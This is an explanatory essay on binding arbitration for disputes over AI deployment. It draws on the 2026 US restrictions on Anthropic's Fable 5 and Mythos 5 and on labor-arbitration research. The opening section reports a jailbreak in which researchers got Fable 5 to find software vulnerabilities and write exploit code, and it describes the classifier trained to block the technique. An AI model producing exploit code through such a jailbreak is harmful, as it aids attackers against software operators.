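# Binding arbitration of disputes over whether an AI system may be deployed

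## Disputes over releasing an AI system, and the ways to end them

A deployment dispute is a disagreement between an AI developer and an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor, over whether, when or on what conditions the developer may release or use a system. Arbitration is one way to end a dispute. A third party hears both sides and issues a binding decision, called the award. Employers and unions have used arbitration for decades to set wages, and baseball clubs use it to set players' salaries. Whether it would suit disputes over AI became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when the US government held back the newest models of two companies and hardly anyone outside the negotiations knew what would satisfy the government.

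### The American restrictions of June and July 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national in any country, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

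The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides never agreed in public on how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the license requirement was a last resort. Anthropic described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself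 and had a great deal of money at stake. It did have some outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

Lutnick made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that no such review was needed (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries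 such as China and Russia. Neither ground specified what Anthropic had to change. According to the company, the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Six days later, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick what criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement, how long that would take, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

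Lutnick lifted the restrictions in steps. On June 26 he exempted Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved US organizations. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government early access to its most advanced future models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, pointed out that the two sides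 had settled through private letters. Neither side published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, so the next developer to receive such a letter will know little more than Anthropic did.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had its dispute before release. On June 26 it opened its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limit, and objected to such a process becoming the norm. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". After testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),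 a unit of the Commerce Department, OpenAI set the general release for July 9. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that anyone had cleared the release, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right on paper, since President Trump's executive order of June 2 makes government review of new models voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid voluntary review. A developer that has just watched a rival lose its two best models for more than two weeks has good reason to treat a request as an order. The terms of the voluntary review are also secret. The White House says it finalized them on August 1, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued a month later to obtain them (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's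 secret rules for AI model release*).

### What each party can do today

A US developer needs no license to release a model unless the government imposes one, so by default it can release the model before any dispute is settled. Once an order arrives, the developer has to resolve the dispute first. Lutnick's letter pointed Anthropic to one formal route, applying for an individual license from the same office that had just imposed the requirement. The company could also negotiate, which it did, or go to court. Courts sometimes act quickly for a developer. In a separate dispute earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions, according to EFF, a digital-rights group.

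Delay makes litigation unattractive. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, observes that a developer recovers much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. OpenAI gains from that argument, but it is hard to dispute. So a developer that wins its case after six months may already have lost most of what it was suing for.

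The regulator's strongest tool in June was the "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license. It takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as fairly routine in the chip trade, where they concern particular buyers, but calls the reach of the June letter unprecedented. A regulator can also make a request instead of issuing an order, as the White House did with OpenAI.

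An auditor or outside tester has far less formal power. California, New York and Illinois require the leading developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will manage severe risks, but Hyperdimensional notes that publication alone does not show whether a company follows its own plan. An auditor who finds that a company has not followed its plan can refuse to endorse a release and can tell the government, but cannot stop the release. The auditor's influence depends on who acts on the findings, and it can be large. The Amazon researchers were not auditors and had no authority over Anthropic, yet the government acted on their report within three days of the launch.

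The people affected fall into two groups with opposite interests. Customers are harmed when a model becomes unavailable. Maldonado mentions hospitals, companies and researchers that were using Fable 5 when access ended, and one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so negotiation resolved the dispute before the lawsuit could. The other group is the people a release might harm, such as the operators of software that an attacker could break into with the model's help. They had no formal part in either dispute, and if anyone represented them, it was the Commerce Department.

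### Six ways to end a disagreement

The methods differ in who makes the decision and in whether the parties must live with it.

| Method | Who decides | Does the outcome bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Only if they reach an agreement |
| Mediation | The parties, with help from a neutral person | Only if they reach an agreement |
| Arbitration | A neutral third party, after hearing both sides | Yes |
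| Expert determination | A specialist whom the parties appoint to answer a defined technical question | Usually, because their contract provides for it |
| Agency decision | A public body, using powers that a statute gives it | Yes, unless the agency or a court reverses it |
| Court judgment | A judge, applying existing law | Yes, subject to appeal |

The least familiar distinction is between arbitration and expert determination. An expert investigates and reports an answer, such as the value of a company's shares or, in an AI case, how often a given jailbreak succeeds. An arbitrator hears arguments and can decide questions with no measurable answer, including what would be fair or prudent.

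Arbitration has two main forms. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator may order any outcome, while in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must adopt one side's proposal unchanged. Dickinson (2014) gives the basic case for both in *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of research on workplace bargaining. A binding procedure guarantees that the dispute will end, which mediation cannot do. The drawback is that people accept an outcome more readily when they have negotiated it themselves.

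Under this classification, the Fable 5 dispute was an agency decision followed by a negotiation in which the same agency was one of the two sides. An arbitrator would remove that dual role, but the parties did not necessarily want one. Anthropic had asked for a "statutory process" in which the government could block unsafe releases under clear rules. Maldonado wanted written notice, a chance to reply and an appeal. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have an agency decide, with the burden of proof on the government, and the courts review the result. All three proposals would leave the first decision with the state but constrain how the state makes it.

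### Whether someone met a rule, and what the terms should be

Labor negotiators distinguish rights disputes from interest disputes. In a rights dispute, the sides disagree over whether someone broke an existing rule, as when a worker claims that a dismissal violated the contract. In an interest dispute, they disagree over what a new rule should be, as when a union and an employer cannot agree on next year's wage.

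The events of June included both. Legion's lawsuit raised a question about an existing rule. The department's power covers exports, and "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national counts as one, so a court would have had to decide whether letting a foreigner send prompts to Fable 5 counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. Users never see the model's source code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the bureau has held that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that bureau opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model masses of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

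A judge could settle that question from statutes and regulations. But no rule fixed how strong the safeguards had to be, who could have Mythos 5 in the meantime, or what Anthropic would owe the government in future, so a ruling would have left open everything the two sides bargained over.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If regulators adopted such a scale and attached consequences to the scores, some future disputes about terms would become disputes about whether a jailbreak scored high enough to trigger a consequence, and a technical expert could answer many of those. Until then, most deployment disputes will be about terms. Courts have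 little law to apply to such disputes, but outside AI they are the kind that arbitration has handled longest.

### The law in force and the evidence available

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to send deployment disputes to binding arbitration. In the United States, export-control law left the June decision to the Commerce Department. The June 2 order sets up a voluntary review with no neutral decision-maker. A compulsory scheme would need a basis in statute, according to a second article in Just Security. The state laws on safety frameworks deal with disclosure.

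There are therefore no arbitration awards in deployment disputes to study, so the evidence has to come from fields that have long used arbitration. Several American states adopted final-offer arbitration for disputes with public employees, Canada has used it in transport and fisheries, and Major League Baseball uses it for salaries. Dickinson warns that such records can mislead. If the hardest disputes go to arbitration and the easy ones to mediation, arbitration will look worse than it is, and two procedures with the same name may follow different rules. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by giving every pair of bargainers the same dispute and changing only the procedure, but their setting is artificial. None of these sources involves a product that might injure people who are not parties to the arbitration.

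### A running example: 4 weeks or 20

To compare the procedures, suppose a developer offers 4 weeks of restricted release for a new model before opening it to everyone. During a restricted release, access is limited to chosen users or uses, or is subject to safeguards. An auditor who has tested the model demands 20 weeks. No rule sets the length of the period, so this is a dispute over terms.

Suppose the case can go to an arbitrator from a pool of qualified people. Each has a preferred award, the number of weeks he or she would order if free to choose. These preferred awards average 12 weeks, with a standard deviation of 4. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the arbitrators would order between 8 and 16 weeks. The developer's offer of 4 weeks and the auditor's demand of 20 are each two standard deviations from the average, so about 2 arbitrators in 100 would order less than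 the developer offers, and about 2 in 100 would order more than the auditor demands. The parties know this distribution but not which arbitrator they will get.

The numbers in this example are for convenience. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less than half the four weeks the developer offers here, and the real disputes of 2026 were about safeguards and lists of approved customers as well as time. Reducing the dispute to weeks makes the effect of a rule change visible. An arbitrator who thinks 11 weeks is right can order 11 under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, if both sides stand by their figures, the same arbitrator has to choose between 4 and 20, and would pick 4 because it is closer to 11.

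## Conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may order any outcome

An arbitrator in a conventional case has a view of the right answer and also knows what each side has asked for. Economists usually model the award as a compromise between the two:

award = w × preferred award + (1 − w) × midpoint of the two offers

The preferred award is the one the arbitrator would choose on the facts alone. The midpoint is halfway between the two final offers. The weight w, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the arbitrator relies on the facts. The arbitrator orders the preferred award if w = 1 and the midpoint if w = 0.

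Suppose the dispute over restricted release goes to an arbitrator who prefers 9 weeks and has a w of 0.5. The midpoint between the developer's 4 weeks and the auditor's 20 is 12, so the award is 10.5. If the auditor demands 28 instead, the midpoint rises to 16 and the award to 12.5. The auditor gains two weeks without any new evidence about the system, because each extra week it demands adds a quarter of a week to the award.

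*Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber, 1983) lists three reasons for experienced arbitrators to give the offers some weight. An award close to what the parties asked for is easier for them to accept, an arbitrator who pleases both sides is more likely to be hired again, and the offers may contain information that the parties cannot convey in any other way. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (Bloom, 1988) adds that averaging two numbers takes less work than weighing evidence. But once the parties know that the arbitrator will draw information from their offers, they have a reason to distort them, which can make the offers less informative.

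### The chilling effect

The same arithmetic produces a chilling effect, in which parties hold back concessions before the hearing because they expect the arbitrator to split the difference. Suppose the auditor comes down from 20 weeks to 16 in the hope of a deal. If the talks fail and the arbitrator learns of the new figure, the midpoint drops to 10 and the award falls by a week to 9.5, with nothing gained in return. Similarly, if the developer raised its offer from 4 weeks to 8, the award would rise to 11.5. Both sides might prefer a settlement at 10 or 11 weeks to the expense of a hearing, but neither wants to move first.

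Conventional arbitration works only if the arbitrator finds out what the parties offered, as labor arbitrators normally do. Farber and Bazerman (1984) note in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* that most labor schemes admit the parties' settlement offers as evidence, while civil courts exclude them.

Bloom points out, however, that with a fixed w the model predicts that both sides will make extreme offers and every dispute will end in an award. In practice, fewer than a third of the wage negotiations that could go to arbitration do so, and the final offers are typically only a few percentage points apart. One possible reason for the parties' restraint is that arbitrators discount offers they find unreasonable.

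Parties are not always worse off when the prospect of arbitration discourages them from negotiating. In *Arbitration*, a review of the economic literature, Benson (1998) argues that the aim should be to keep down the total cost of resolving disputes, and that parties may skip long negotiations because a hearing is cheaper. A developer losing sales every week could well be better off with a quick award than with an agreement that takes longer to reach.

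### Why awards near the midpoint prove little

Practitioners have long believed that arbitrators split the difference between the parties' offers, but finding that awards fall near the midpoint would not confirm this. Farber (1981) explained why in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*. The parties form an expectation of the award and place their offers around it, so the expected award determines the midpoint, even if the midpoint has no influence on the award.

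In the running example, the arbitrators in the pool prefer 12 weeks on average, and the parties offer 4 and 20. If every arbitrator ignored the offers, the average award would still be 12, the midpoint of the offers. Now take a more dangerous system, for which the arbitrators would prefer 20 weeks on average. The parties, knowing this, might offer 12 and 28. Awards would then average 20, again the midpoint. A researcher comparing the two disputes would see awards rise with the offers and could easily conclude that w was 0, when it was 1.

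Adding the facts of each case to the analysis helps only partly, because the arbitrator and the parties know things about a dispute that are missing from the researcher's data. Bloom and another economist, Orley Ashenfelter, tried a different approach with police pay disputes in New Jersey, where the same arbitrators decided some cases under conventional rules and others under final-offer rules. By Bloom's own account, the answer changed with the details of the statistical model. Researchers avoided these problems by inventing the cases, which let them choose the offers.

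### What professional arbitrators did with invented cases

Bazerman and Farber mailed 25 hypothetical wage disputes, each one paragraph long, to 584 arbitrators, 59 of whom decided all 25. The researchers varied inflation, recent pay increases elsewhere in the industry, local wages, the present wage, the employer's finances, and the two offers. They set the offers without regard to whether the facts supported them, so if awards moved with the offers, the offers had to be the cause.

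In one case, a radio company in fair financial health offered a raise of 1.4% and the union wanted 13.2%. Inflation was 11%, and comparable raises were running at about 8%. The arbitrators awarded 7.9% on average, close to the comparable raises and not far from the 7.3% midpoint between the two proposals. Separating these two influences takes more than one case, and it was possible here because there were 25 cases with different combinations of these figures.

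The results ruled out both extremes. Arbitrators did not simply split the difference, and they did not ignore the offers either. With w held constant across cases, the best estimate was 0.64. The model fitted better when w could change with the gap between the offers:

| Gap between the offers, in percentage points | Estimated weight on the facts (w) |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 4.0 | 0.49 |
| 6.8 (the average) | 0.65 |
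| 9.5 | 0.76 |
| 12.2 | 0.84 |

When the parties nearly agreed, arbitrators mostly ratified what was left between them. When they were far apart, arbitrators fell back on their own reading of the facts. It follows that a party can ask for too much. In Bazerman and Farber's illustration, the facts point to a raise of 6% and management offers 5%. A union that demands 10% gets 6.7%, and one that demands 15% gets 6.9%, but one that demands 20% is back at 6.7%. Even the gain from 10% to 15% depends on management standing still. If management responds by cutting its offer to 2%, the award falls to about 6.4%. (The paper prints 5.1%, apparently because the sum leaves out the part contributed by the offers.)

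Farber and Bazerman then analyzed a slightly larger set of answers to the same mailing, 1,522 decisions by 64 arbitrators. About a quarter of the awards exactly equaled one side's offer, and another 196 fell outside the range of the offers. They attributed this to the study's design, which set offers independently of the facts. In some cases the two offers were both far too high or both far too low, and many arbitrators felt they could not go beyond them. After treating these cases separately, they estimated a w of 0.86 at the average gap, again rising as the offers moved apart. The two analyses differ most for offers that are close together, where w is near zero in the first and near 0.75 in the second. In the published version of the first study, Bazerman and Farber (1985) concluded that the facts outweighed the offers in all cases.

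Bloom was not persuaded. Some of the offers must have looked like mistakes given the facts, and an arbitrator who awards exactly the union's figure when the facts support going beyond it is clearly responding to the offer. Excluding those cases removes some of the best evidence that offers influence awards.

Bloom ran a more realistic version, using four police pay disputes from New Jersey files of 1980 to 1983. Arbitrators received the background, the arguments, statistical exhibits and the criteria in the state's arbitration law. Bloom wrote three versions of each case, identical except for the offers, mailed out 527 exercises and got 55 decisions back. In two versions of the North Bergen case, the town offered no raise. When the union asked for 9%, the average award was 4.3%. When it asked for 14% on the same facts, the average award was 7.0%. Splitting the difference would have given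 4.5% and 7%. Only nine arbitrators decided these two versions, but the pooled results from all four towns look similar. The midpoint between the offers had an estimated weight of 0.88, and once Bloom accounted for it, differences in the facts between towns had no detectable effect. Bloom also found no sign that arbitrators trusted the offers less when they were far apart.

Only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint, and the rest were scattered around it. Bloom's explanation is that arbitrators do weigh the facts, but each in a different way, so across many arbitrators their judgments look like random noise around the midpoint.

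The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Bloom's estimate of 0.88 has a standard error of 0.28, so the data are also consistent with a weight on the offers as low as about 0.3. Bazerman and Farber's first estimate for the average gap, 0.35, is within that range. With 55 decisions on four sets of facts, Bloom had little chance of detecting a modest effect of the facts, or a weight that changed with the gap. Bazerman and Farber had far more decisions, but their offers contained no information about the case, which gave arbitrators an unusually good reason to disregard them. Real offers reflect the facts to some degree, so real arbitrators probably rely on them more than the 1984 estimate of 0.86 for w implies. In both experiments, only about one arbitrator in ten supplied usable decisions, and the arbitrators were not paid and did not have future appointments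 depending on their answers.

Benson reviewed these studies and concluded that arbitrators "do much more than split the difference". That seems right, but they may still do a good deal of splitting, and the offers clearly affect the award. The idea that exaggeration eventually backfires is plausible and would explain why real offers stay moderate, but the direct evidence for it comes from one mailing.

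### How far an exaggerated demand gets

Which of these accounts is true matters to an auditor deciding how much to ask for. The table below assumes that the arbitrator prefers 9 weeks and the developer keeps its offer at 4. The middle column holds w at 0.5. In the right-hand column, w is zero when the offers are equal, reaches 0.5 at the present gap of 16 weeks, and keeps rising along the kind of curve that Bazerman and Farber fitted to their wage cases.

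| Auditor's demand | Award if w stays at 0.5 | Award if w rises with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| 28 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
| 37 weeks | 14.8 weeks | 11.8 weeks |
| 60 weeks | 20.5 weeks | 11.0 weeks |

If arbitrators discount extreme offers, the auditor can gain at most about nine days, by asking for 37 weeks, and raising the demand further lowers the award. The auditor therefore has no reason to make an absurd demand, but still has reason to ask for somewhat more than the evidence supports, especially since it does not know which arbitrator will decide and cannot tell exactly which demand would produce the largest award.

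The developer has less room to exaggerate than the auditor, because it cannot offer less than zero weeks, while the auditor's demand has no upper limit. With w at 0.5, cutting the developer's offer from 4 weeks to zero would lower the award by only one week. A very low offer also gives the auditor more reason to raise its demand. As long as the midpoint is below the arbitrator's preferred award, a higher demand raises the award however skeptical the arbitrator becomes, because it raises the midpoint and any shift of weight toward the facts raises the award as well. If the developer offers zero and the arbitrator prefers 9 weeks, this holds for every demand up to 18 weeks. A developer that wants a moderate opponent should therefore start with a credible figure.

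Arbitrators may also rely on the parties' offers more in AI cases than in wage cases. A wage arbitrator can look up inflation and what similar workers earn. An arbitrator setting a period of restricted release has few earlier decisions to compare with, and one who is unsure of the right answer has more reason to choose a figure between the parties' numbers.

### Reasons, criteria and sealed offers

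Bloom's experiment gives little support for relying on written reasons as a safeguard. The arbitrators had a list of statutory criteria, and each wrote a paragraph explaining the award. Almost all of them justified it by the facts, but the awards still followed the midpoint. While preparing the cases, Bloom had noticed that the arguments in the original files never supported only one figure. The same points about comparable pay or a town's finances could justify a range of raises, so an arbitrator could pick a number near the middle and give sincere reasons for it. Bloom did not test a version without written reasons, so requiring them may have helped a little.

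Reasons in a deployment dispute would have the same weakness. "The tests found serious gaps in the safeguards, so a longer restricted release is prudent" supports 10 weeks as well as 16. Criteria would constrain the award much more if they tied findings to numbers. For instance, a schedule could start at 4 weeks and add a stated period for each unresolved flaw above a given severity, using a scale like the one Anthropic and its partners are drafting for jailbreaks. The parties would then argue about how severe each flaw was, which further testing can help determine, and an inflated demand would have little effect. But a schedule would be rigid, and one written for jailbreaks might not cover the next kind of risk. The arbitrator would then have to choose a number without it.

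Farber proposed a more direct remedy, a closed-offer procedure in which the arbitrator never sees what the parties offered each other. The award then can't depend on the offers, so w is 1 by design, and either side can make a concession without moving the award against itself. The parties lose the assurance that the award will fall between their positions, since a few arbitrators in the pool would order less than the developer offers or more than the auditor demands. In a milder version, the arbitrator would write down a preferred award with reasons, then open the offers and explain any change. The offers could still influence the result, but the parties would see by how much.

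A demand is easiest to seal from the arbitrator when it is only a bargaining position. It is harder to seal when it also appears in evidence the arbitrator has to read, such as an auditor's test report, which will often recommend a period of restricted release.

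## Final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's proposal

In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must adopt one of the two offers as the award, whereas a sealed offer cannot influence the award. Because the arbitrator cannot choose a compromise, a party that exaggerates does not pull the award toward its own position and only makes the other side's proposal look more reasonable.

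The economist Carl Stevens brought this rule to scholars' attention in 1966, in an article on whether compulsory arbitration was compatible with bargaining. Stevens expected the fear of losing outright to draw the two offers together, and hoped it would make the parties settle before a hearing. Experimenters later tested that hope in the laboratory. Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, describes the aim as a paradox in which the best arbitration procedure is the one that people use least. Stevens may not have been the first to propose the rule. Geare mentions a claim that Val Scott, an engineer from Toronto, had used it in 1964, and adds that others dispute whether it was new even then.

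### How far apart the offers end up

Suppose everyone knows that the arbitrator prefers exactly 12 weeks of restricted release. The offer closer to 12 wins, so each side keeps moving closer than the other until both offer 12, as the economist Vincent Crawford pointed out in 1979. Ashenfelter and Bloom explain in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1983) that conventional arbitration would produce the same result, because neither side would accept a deal worse than the 12 weeks it could get at a hearing. The choice between the two rules matters when the parties are unsure what the arbitrator prefers.

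*An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) work out what the parties would do in that case. Both assume that the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the award they prefer, so the developer wins if that award is below the midpoint of the two offers and the auditor wins if it is above.

In the running example, the developer offers 4 weeks and the auditor offers 20. The midpoint is 12, so each side wins half the time and the average award is 12 weeks. If the developer raises its offer to 7 while the auditor stays at 20, the midpoint rises to 13.5, the developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%, and the average award falls to 11.6 weeks. The developer therefore gains by conceding, whereas under conventional arbitration a concession moved the award against the party that made it.

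It can also concede too much, because a higher offer wins more often but gives the developer less when it wins. To find the best offer, write d for the developer's offer, a for the auditor's and m for the midpoint. F(m) is the share of arbitrators who prefer less than m, and f(m) is the density there, meaning the share of arbitrators per week of the scale close to m. The average award is then:

average award = d × F(m) + a × (1 − F(m))

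If the developer raises its offer by a small amount, it pays that amount in the share F(m) of cases that it wins. The midpoint moves by half as much, which brings a few more arbitrators over to the developer's side, and each of them saves it a − d weeks. The developer should stop where the cost and the gain are equal:

(a − d) × f(m) / 2 = F(m)

The auditor faces the same calculation in reverse:

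(a − d) × f(m) / 2 = 1 − F(m)

The left-hand sides are identical, so F(m) must equal one half, which makes m, the midpoint of the two offers, the median preferred award. Substituting one half into either equation gives a gap of 1/f(m) between the offers, so they lie 1/(2f(m)) above and below the median, where f(m) is the density at the median. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gap is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations.

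With a standard deviation of 4 weeks, the density at the median is about 0.1 per week and the two sides' proposals are 10 weeks apart. The developer offers 7 weeks and the auditor demands 17. The table shows why the developer would not move from 7 while the auditor asks for 17.

| Developer's offer | Chance that the developer wins | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 19% | 13.8 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 35% | 12.4 weeks |
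| 7 weeks | 50% | 12.0 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 65% | 12.5 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 73% | 13.3 weeks |

The rule discourages extreme offers but still leaves the parties far apart. Brams and Merrill found that the offers stay two or more standard deviations apart for most common distributions, and concluded that the procedure may not produce the convergence its supporters wanted. An arbitrator who thinks 12 weeks is right has to order 7 or 17. Across the whole pool of arbitrators, the award differs from the arbitrator's preferred figure by an average of about 2.6 weeks.

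The result depends on how arbitrators choose. Rabow's 1985 response to Brams and Merrill used a different model of the arbitrator and found final offers very effective. Experiments on conventional arbitration suggested that the two sides' offers shift an arbitrator's idea of the right award toward the midpoint between them, but Ashenfelter and Bloom point out that this doesn't change which final offer the arbitrator picks. An arbitrator who starts at 11 weeks and moves toward a midpoint of 12 is still below 12, and so still picks the developer's offer.

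In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill later proposed a hybrid that does bring the offers together. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the offers, the arbitrator picks the closer offer. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator orders the preferred award itself. Each side therefore risks less by conceding. For example, if the arbitrator prefers 5 weeks, a developer that raises its offer from 7 weeks to 8 still gets 5. When preferred awards follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, both sides do best to keep conceding until their offers meet at the median.

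### Predictable arbitrators and cautious parties

The gap between the offers is proportional to the parties' uncertainty about the arbitrator. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 weeks, the offers would be 9.5 and 14.5 weeks. If it were 8 weeks, as it easily could be in the first dispute over a new kind of system, they would be 2 and 22 weeks. Published criteria and a record of earlier awards would bring the offers closer together.

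Farber showed, however, that the contract zone, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to going to arbitration, grows with their uncertainty about the arbitrator. Parties who dislike risk will concede more to avoid a bigger gamble. An unpredictable arbitrator therefore leaves more room for a settlement but produces more extreme awards when the parties fail to reach one.

Farber also showed that the more risk-averse side makes a more moderate offer and wins more often, but does worse in negotiation. Suppose the auditor is cautious enough to accept a guaranteed 10.8 weeks in place of an even chance of 7 or 17, while the developer cares only about the average. The auditor's best demand drops from 17 weeks to 15, and the developer's best offer hardly changes, at 6.8. The auditor now wins 61% of the time, but the average award is 11.8 weeks, and the auditor would accept anything above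 11.0 to avoid the gamble. Any settlement will therefore fall between 11.0 and 11.8 weeks, below the 12 that the typical arbitrator prefers.

Either side could be the cautious one in a real dispute. A small developer with one product might not survive a 17-week delay, but Google could. An auditor might fear a short release period more than it values a long one, because one serious accident would ruin its reputation.

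### Whole packages or one issue at a time

Deployment disputes usually involve several terms, as the one over Fable 5 did. Under a final-offer rule, the arbitrator could choose between the two sides' complete packages or between their offers on each term. American states have tried both methods. Wisconsin used packages for its public employees, Michigan decided each issue separately, and New Jersey put the pay items into one package and kept other matters separate.

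According to Powers, Stevens distrusted package offers because an arbitrator might have to choose between two extreme positions, "each of which was unworkable". Tulis, a later critic whom Powers also cites, thought that packages would tempt parties to include outrageous items. *Final Offer Arbitration* (Mojašević, 2016) describes Crawford's related worry that, when many issues are in dispute, both proposals may contain wasteful terms that the arbitrator cannot fix.

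Powers argues the opposite. In a mathematical model with two issues, a party that adds an unreasonable item to its package makes the whole package less likely to win, so it does best to keep every item moderate. Suppose the developer and the auditor also disagree about a second restricted period, for a version of the AI model that can operate users' computers. Arbitrators' views on the second period also average 12 weeks with a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between their views on the two periods is 0.5. If the arbitrator decides each period separately, the offers on each are 7 and 17 weeks, as before. If the arbitrator must choose a whole package, Powers's formula gives offers of 7.7 and 16.3 weeks on each.

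Packages therefore narrow the offers, but this advantage shrinks as the correlation between an arbitrator's strictness on the two issues rises, and it disappears when arbitrators are always equally strict on both. Powers adds that packages make the result more uncertain, which should encourage settlement, but the increase in uncertainty is small in this example. Deciding the periods separately produces a total of 14, 24 or 34 weeks, each with probability one-third. Choosing between packages produces about 15 or 33 weeks, with equal probability. The standard deviation rises only from 8.2 to 8.7 weeks.

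Packages matter in a deployment dispute mainly because the terms depend on one another, which the model leaves out. It assumes that both parties add up the issues using the same weights, as they might with wages and insurance benefits. But a short restricted release may be safe only with strong safeguards. Suppose the developer proposes 7 weeks with access for 50 customers, and the auditor proposes 17 weeks with access for 500. An arbitrator who decides the two terms separately could order 7 weeks with 500 customers, which neither side proposed and the auditor might consider dangerous. An arbitrator choosing between packages could not order that combination, but might have to accept an otherwise good release plan with one unacceptable clause. A sensible compromise would be to group the terms that affect each other, as New Jersey grouped its pay items, and decide the rest separately.

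### How one side can win most of the cases fairly

If both parties make equally ambitious offers and the arbitrators are impartial, each should win about half the time. In New Jersey, police unions won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the early cases, which led some to question the arbitrators' integrity. Ashenfelter and Bloom examined the awards of 1978 to 1980 to find out whether those doubts were justified.

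A union and a town could use conventional arbitration if both agreed, and otherwise had to use final-offer arbitration. The same panel of arbitrators decided both kinds of case, so the conventional awards gave an independent measure of what those arbitrators considered fair.

| Year | Average employer offer | Average union offer | Average conventional award | Final-offer cases won by unions | Share predicted for impartial arbitrators |
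|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 68% | 58% |
| 1979 | 6.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 65% | 70% |
| 1980 | 5.7% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 73% | 70% |

The offers explain most of the imbalance. In 1980 the average union asked for a raise 0.3 percentage points above the average conventional award, while the average employer offered 2.6 points below it. An impartial arbitrator would usually find the union's figure closer to their own preferred award. The last column gives a rough prediction for each year. It treats the year's average offers as a single case and assumes that arbitrators' preferred awards had the same average and spread as the conventional awards. The prediction is close to the actual result in 1979 and 1980.

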